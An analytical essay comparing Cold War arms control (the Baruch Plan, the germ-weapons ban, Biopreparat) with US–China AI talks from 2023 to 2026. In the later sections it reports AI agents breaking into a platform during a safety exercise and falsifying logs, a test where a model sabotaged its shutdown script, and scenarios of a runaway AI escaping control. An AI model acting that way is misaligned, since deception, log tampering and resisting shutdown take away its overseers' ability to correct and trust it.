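That autumn Soviet diplomats worried that they looked opposed to any checks. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". On November 7 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. The historian David Holloway describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch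 Plan*.

Holloway does not see the proposal as a missed opportunity. Molotov wanted the inspection bodies to operate within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the cables do not suggest that he considered stopping it. The cables are consistent with an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly.

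At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

### Bad terms, Stalin or distrust

One explanation is that the terms were unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by RAND researchers who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse, but they cannot explain why he started his crash programme, which began ten months before Baruch spoke.

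Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the strongest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building one. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so Stalin's determination rested partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had outlawed war. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

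Distrust made agreement even harder. Early in 1946 the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and the public learned of a Soviet atomic spy ring. But more trust would not have removed the conflict over inspection, since each government had military reasons for its position.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right, and a deal in which the United States gave up something important early would probably have failed too. But nobody offered Stalin such a deal, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

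The timing was bad because each side expected to be better off later. The Americans thought they could stay ahead, and Stalin thought he could catch up. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on missile limits only after each could destroy the other. But in the meantime their combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

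### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that it would give them up and keep only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

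The United States gave up little by this decision, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Germs were also cheap, so poorer countries could copy American work and gain a weapon that threatened American cities. Public anger also contributed to the decision. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests.

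Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this condition in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

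The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the equipment for both is much the same. The convention has no inspectors. Moscow would not have accepted them, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find a hidden programme. Since the United States had already renounced the weapons, it thought it had little to lose from a weak treaty. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto, which Baruch had wanted to prevent. No government used the procedure until 2022, when Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine and the council declined to investigate.

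### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it and became one of its three official custodians. At about the same time, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov was persuading Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that their country was falling behind. By 1974 the government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines.

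Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a system of about forty sites with some 30,000 workers. The total may have reached 60,000 if the army and other ministries are included. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make germs that antibiotics could not kill. Some specialists think Alibek exaggerated what the scientists achieved, but other defectors and foreign visitors confirmed that the programme existed and was very large.

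Nixon's example did not persuade Soviet leaders to stop. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. A government that is cheating can easily believe its rival is cheating too, and without inspectors the United States could not prove it had stopped.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records.

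A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an accident at a military laboratory that autumn, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow repeated the story about meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences, and several respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city. They found that on April 2 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cattle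 had died farther along the same line.

The truth therefore took thirteen years to emerge, and it depended on an accident, two brave doctors and the collapse of the Soviet government. Satellites exposed the radar near Krasnoyarsk, but in Sverdlovsk they could photograph only the buildings, not the bacteria growing inside them.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev in private. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw large fermenters and chambers for testing explosives. Their hosts obstructed them, but they left convinced that the Soviet Union was making weapons. Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992, although Russia never opened its military laboratories to the same visitors.

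### The inspection protocol

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft. It said the visits would not catch cheats but would expose its defensive research and its companies' trade secrets.

The first part of this argument was strong for small programmes. A germ factory needs little space, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. The Pentagon had recently built one in Nevada from ordinary commercial parts, using harmless bacteria, to see how easily terrorists could do so unnoticed. But Biopreparat was large, and the visitors of 1991 had recognised a weapons programme within days, despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. Regular visits might have made a programme of that size very hard to run.

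The wish to protect secrets had mattered for longer. Coe and Vaynman quote Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, as saying that Washington gave up the chance of routine inspections in Russia "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". Washington did so even though it was unsure throughout the 1990s whether the Russian programme had ended.

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because they too come from factories with peaceful uses. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies opposed giving inspectors free access to every American military site. Yet a 1993 convention banned chemical weapons and created an inspection agency. A biological ban is harder to check, because a laboratory can regrow a germ from a single vial, while an army needs tons of a chemical to fight a war. But the chemical convention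 shows that governments can agree on access to civilian factories when they want to.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons achieved its aim, because the United States did not need them even if the Soviet Union kept its own. A country can safely disarm this way only when a rival's cheating would not put it in serious danger. In 1946 the atomic bomb was too valuable for either side to take that risk. Nixon's decision also left the United States with nothing to trade for Soviet inspections.

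### The agreements nobody lists

People looking for precedents usually begin with agreements that governments reached, which creates a selection problem. Suppose two rivals recognised a shared danger on 100 occasions and reached agreement on 20, and that the negotiators were friends in 16 of those 20 cases. If they were also friends in 64 of the 80 failures, friendship made no difference, since 20% of the talks succeeded with it and 20% without. If they were friends in only 16 of the failures, half the talks between friends succeeded and only about 6% of the others did. Someone who studies only the 20 successes cannot tell these situations apart.

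A list of agreements also omits the talks that failed. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that those talks failed and similar talks in 1969–1972 succeeded because satellites had improved in between. In 1978 and 1979 the two governments tried to ban weapons that attack satellites, but they reached no agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. A list may even include a failure as a success, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which looked like an achievement of détente for most of the 1970s.

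Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that researchers tend to treat the failed Baruch Plan as a warning. But one failure is a small sample, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their own study of the plan.

In the best count of arms control agreements, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman finds about 225 since 1713. That makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Fewer were voluntary agreements between rivals, because the 225 include terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between countries with fairly good relations. Vaynman claims only that changes of leader help rivals reach agreements on average, so the failure of the Baruch Plan a year after Truman replaced Roosevelt does not contradict the claim.

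Coe and Vaynman measure the problem by spending. The arms races they studied, from the 1920s to Iraq in the 1990s, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of what inspectors might learn did not cause all of that spending, since some talks failed for other reasons and some succeeded.

Neither figure is the probability that rivals who share a danger will reach an agreement. Calculating that would require counting every occasion on which they could have tried, and many left no record because nobody thought a proposal was worth making.

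## US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of AI in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and resumed in 2026, after a new American AI model alarmed both governments. By November 2026 the two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but had not accepted any limits on building AI.

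### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese delegation included officials from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

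Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese officials treated it as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The newspaper names only American participants, so Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently.

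In public, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments issued no joint statement, as China-US Focus had expected. Later that year they agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

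### One sentence on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan writes in the Indian newspaper Mint that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing to it meant China would publicly differ from a close partner.

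The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyse warning data or recommend targets. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests looking for red lines that both sides could accept.

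Neither government can check from outside whether the other is keeping the promise. Verification matters less for this promise than it did for missiles, because neither government has much to gain by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. Sullivan, who helped negotiate the statement, values it mainly as proof that the two countries can manage a risk together while competing.

### The Mythos model and the Beijing summit

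Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but they favoured leaving AI alone and showed little interest. That changed in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company restricted access to it. It could help attackers break into banks, hospitals and government databases. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

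Mythos also showed that the Americans were ahead, though people disagreed about how far. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". But that month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put the American lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald.

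During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said that the two countries would work out how to keep such models away from "non-state actors" (*Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead*, 2026). This was a third-party danger, like the spread of nuclear weapons. Bessent said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. He also said that Washington would put American best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. He said its purpose was to improve the governance of AI for the whole world.

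### The September agreement

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. But when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, they also discussed trade. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in only one sentence, at the end. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

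Xi came to Washington four days later. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi put it differently at the White House, calling for AI to remain "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

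| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |

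The two texts differ most over what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept saying "AI". The differences over dates and status are small and could be due to drafting. Neither text commits either country to anything beyond talking and setting up a channel.

Washington quickly emphasised those limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

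### What the incident channel would carry

Reporters compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also interviewed by VOA, suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

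Triolo pointed out that a government can report only what it knows. The United States and China would each first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other.

The channel would mainly be used to prevent misunderstandings. Tsinghua CISS warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack and explain how to stop the agent. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government could use the channel to disguise a real attack as an accident.

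Such reports would be more sensitive than complaints under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which concerned events that both crews had seen. An AI alert might reveal to a rival which model had misbehaved and what weakness it had exploited, and a government might prefer to say nothing if it thought the other side would not find out. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

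### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A Chinese report of the speech described the two countries as "currently establishing" the dialogue (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026).

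Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Most of the American account comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and from Trump's remarks to journalists, reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

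| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | The leaders agreed that humans must always be involved | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | No separate pledge | Xi said it must always remain |
| Reducing risk | The leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi called for more communication and coordination |
| Taiwan | No mention in these remarks | Trump said he did not support its independence |

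The understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. In describing it, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the last would let a general order an attack and leave the choice of targets to machines.

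China has neither confirmed nor publicly denied Bessent's account. The sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons but rests on Bessent's description of a short meeting. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a satellite photograph of a missile launch cannot show whether a person or a machine chose the target. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations.

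Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still, as he gave no details or dates. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction, since a private arrangement with Xi would give no international body power over American companies. But in September he had wanted to leave AI where it was, so his position had changed in two months.

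It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua did not mention the dialogue in its account of the meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Beijing's fear of containment

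Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that AI safety could become another way to hold back Chinese technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Xi had hinted at the same worry in July, when he said AI must stay under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Washington cites national security as the reason for its export controls.

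American officials have given Beijing grounds for suspicion. Bessent spoke of spreading American values through the rules. Jeannette Chu, a former export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the dialogue because it would show Americans where Chinese AI was succeeding and failing. She warned that without it the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was trying to persuade sceptical Americans, but a Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to share fewer technical details at the next meeting.

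China wants a larger part in writing the rules for AI. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two United Nations initiatives. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. A worldwide organisation would suit China, which trails the United States in technology but has many diplomatic partners. For much the same reason, the Trump administration prefers to deal with China alone. Asia Times also reported that Chinese state media claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race.

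Chinese concern about AI may still be sincere. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at a security conference in Munich in February 2026, before Mythos appeared. Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI published in The Korea Times. Chinese companies have been slower. Only five of the ten leading developers published safety test results with any model they released over the previous year.

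### Washington's fear of losing its lead

In June 2026, a month after announcing the talks, Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain" in the AI contest, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Many in Washington believe that the first country to build an AI that can improve itself will stay ahead for good. On that view, even a short delay for safety could be disastrous.

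Some Americans also doubt that China is being candid. Chinese officials say they care more about putting AI to work in factories and services than about building the most powerful system. Sullivan broadly believes them. Remler does not, and thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power. He wants the United States to bargain with its own interests in mind. Some Americans remember that China obtained easier terms as a poorer country when it joined the World Trade Organization, and they expect it to plead weakness again. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an "industrial scale" by using their answers to train cheaper ones, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

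These fears leave room for only a modest agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. China is close enough to think it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. McGuire still saw value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Brookings and Tsinghua University have also held unofficial talks for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman says these talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other.

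### Whether to bargain over chips

Access to chips is the one thing Beijing has consistently asked about and Washington could grant. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States should consider loosening its chip export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Triolo argues that tighter controls will antagonise China and make technical talks harder. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep chips out of the talks and limit them to cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They cite the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason to send technical experts along with senior officials.

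The administration has kept chip controls separate from the AI talks and has made the controls stricter. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi still met Trump and called for closer work on AI safety. China had also agreed to the nuclear statement in 2024 while American chip controls were in force. So the controls have not prevented small agreements that required little of China. They could matter much more if Washington asked China to limit its models, because China would then be giving up ground to a competitor that was already restricting its supply of chips.

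Washington's leverage may also be shrinking. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that China can buy with a licence, but Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump said he could accept selling China no chips at all, but that China would then make them itself.

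## Whether the Cold War record carries over to AI

People who want the United States and China to agree on more than dialogue often reason from the Cold War. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals have cooperated when a shared danger outweighed their rivalry.
2. AI poses such a danger to both the United States and China.
3. Therefore the two countries can cooperate on AI.

Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison made a well-known version of this argument in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wrote that even adversaries racing to build nuclear weapons had found "islands of shared interests", such as keeping the bomb from other states. They thought the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had a brief chance to do the same. They rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that no great power had ever forgone a technology it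 feared a rival might use against it. They wanted Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately, with advice from scientists in both countries, and eventually an agency like the IAEA.

The first premise depends on how one judges whether a danger "outweighed" a rivalry. If the only evidence is that the rivals cooperated, the premise cannot be false and predicts nothing. If the test is the size of the danger, the premise is wrong, because in 1946 both superpowers recognised the atomic danger and neither accepted the other's plan. Some cooperation also happened mainly because the rivals had to give up little. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, did not require either navy to give up any ships.

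The Cold War record shows that rivals have sometimes cooperated when each gained from a particular agreement and could either detect cheating in time or withstand it. This implies only that some cooperation on AI is possible, which the talks since 2024 have already shown. How much more cooperation is possible depends on the kind of danger.

### Terrorists or a runaway AI as the common enemy

The United States and China became partners in the 1970s because both feared the Soviet Union. Terrorists armed with AI, or an AI beyond human control, might seem to pose a similar shared threat today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats both as threats to national security, alongside rival states. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country could handle such threats alone.

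Terrorists with AI are a poor parallel to the Soviet Union as a shared threat to the United States and China. AI might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but no group has anything like the 30 divisions that Moscow had on China's border in 1969. During the Cold War, Washington gave China intelligence and sold it arms because a stronger China was a problem for Moscow. Terrorists, however, would probably get advanced AI from an American or Chinese developer, through theft, misuse or free download. This third-party danger therefore gives each government reason to want tighter control of the other's developers.

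A runaway AI fits the role of shared threat better, but only after it has escaped. If it were copying itself between computers in two rival countries, each government would want the other to be good at fighting it. They could share what they knew about its methods, much as China gave the United States its recordings of Soviet missile tests.

Until an AI escapes human control, states have no enemy to fight. Chinese leaders in the Cold War could see Soviet troops, but by American accounts, Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 treated runaway AI as almost theoretical. The evidence that AI could resist human control is stronger now, though some of it comes from artificial tests. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite one such test by the research group Palisade. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut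 it down. It did so in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown.

One of the two rivals would probably have built the runaway AI, perhaps by taking risks to get ahead of the other. To prevent an escape, each would have to restrain its own developers and trust the other to do the same. This mutual danger calls for limits and checks that the partnership against Moscow never needed. Even after an escape, each government might suspect the other of releasing the system on purpose. More speculatively, a capable AI might offer to help one country against the other, which would divide rivals more easily than friends.

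### Keeping powerful models from others

The Cold War precedents apply best to dangers from third parties. Bessent has said the United States and China should keep the most dangerous models from non-state actors, and Tsinghua CISS calls preventing misuse by such actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson goes much further and proposes a new détente based on AI arms control. The two countries would use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. The leading companies would also agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

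Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how governments and developers might stop the spread of advanced AI. Developing it takes large numbers of specialised chips, much as building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments would track the chips, look for smuggling, and require features that report a chip's location. Developers would guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without training it. Developers would also build models that detect and refuse dangerous requests.

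Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. Someone who steals a model can make as many copies as their computers can store. Others can also catch up quickly. Ferguson cites Anthropic's own estimate that open models and foreign programmes would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, which other people have used to build over 180,000 new models. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would take away a successful way for these companies to win users. It would affect OpenAI and Anthropic much less, because they don't publish the weights of their best models.

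Chip controls create a conflict that the superpowers did not have when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Soviet Union already had its own uranium and thousands of warheads, so controls on nuclear material restricted other countries. American chip controls mainly restrict China, so Washington would be asking Beijing to help guard a technology that it refuses to sell to Beijing.

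### Racing and sabotage

The superpowers limited their missiles once neither could win a war by building more. Researchers at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty also became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If the first country to build a self-improving AI would stay ahead permanently, the two rivals are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

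The Cipher Brief article argues that there is no such prize because AI improves continuously and no single threshold gives a decisive advantage. If that is right, a country loses less by holding back, but negotiators would also have no obvious point at which to set a limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already vulnerable to each other, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to spoil its training runs, hack its data centres or bomb them. Governments could make this safer by saying in advance how they would respond, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

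One of their own historical examples counts against their argument. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did so. Neither did the Soviet Union in 1969, and China kept its bomb. Nuclear deterrence is also simpler, because a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. With AI, it would have to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's unfinished model will be able to do. It could start a war for nothing if it guessed wrong, and if it waited too long, the developer might already have copied the weights elsewhere.

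Ferguson has a different reason to expect a deal. He accepts that Soviet leaders refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, but thinks China should negotiate now because it is exposed to an American cyberattack while it is behind. He compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the bomb. But Stalin responded to that monopoly with a crash programme and refused foreign inspectors. A cyberweapon is easier to use than an atomic bomb, so Xi may have more to fear than Stalin did. Even so, a limit that preserved the American lead would leave China exposed, so China would probably want something else in return, such as chips.

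### The case against an AI treaty

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded chip companies, oppose any AI treaty with China. They call the idea a category error because arms control counts and limits weapons, while AI is a general technology that depends on chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. They also expect China to cheat, because American law would hold American companies to a treaty but nothing would hold Chinese companies to it. They argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up, since it is behind. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

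Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet Union cheated, as the radar near Krasnoyarsk and the secret germ weapons programme showed. But they also claim that arms treaties limited what Americans could learn about the weapons they covered. That is hard to reconcile with a treaty that protected spy satellites, or with the 1987 treaty, which let American officers live for years outside a Soviet missile factory. The Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the 1987 treaty under the eyes of inspectors, and it cheated most on the germ weapons ban, which had no inspections.

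Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has some of the same weaknesses. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but they want Washington to control who gets it. An embargo is easier to run than a treaty because few companies make the best chips, but it also depends on knowing where the chips go. They admit that enforcement has gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. Dodge and Hochberg also don't explain how going as fast as possible would keep AI under control, although they warn that models are starting to act to protect themselves.

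### What the nuclear comparison is used for

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons know that the two are very different. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on this comparison to discuss the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She finds that the comparison can be useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

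Some lessons are unexpected. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind to give them time. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The locks on American nuclear weapons raised a similar worry.

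However, Hatz's method favours her conclusion. She included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so scholars who thought the comparison useless and ignored it are missing. She also searched only in English, so the review contains little about how Chinese researchers see the same history.

### Private, fast and hard to tell apart

Kissinger and Allison themselves stressed three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital, so there are fewer physical objects to count. AI also advances too fast for long negotiations. The first missile talks took two and a half years, and a treaty limiting particular AI abilities could be out of date before it was signed.

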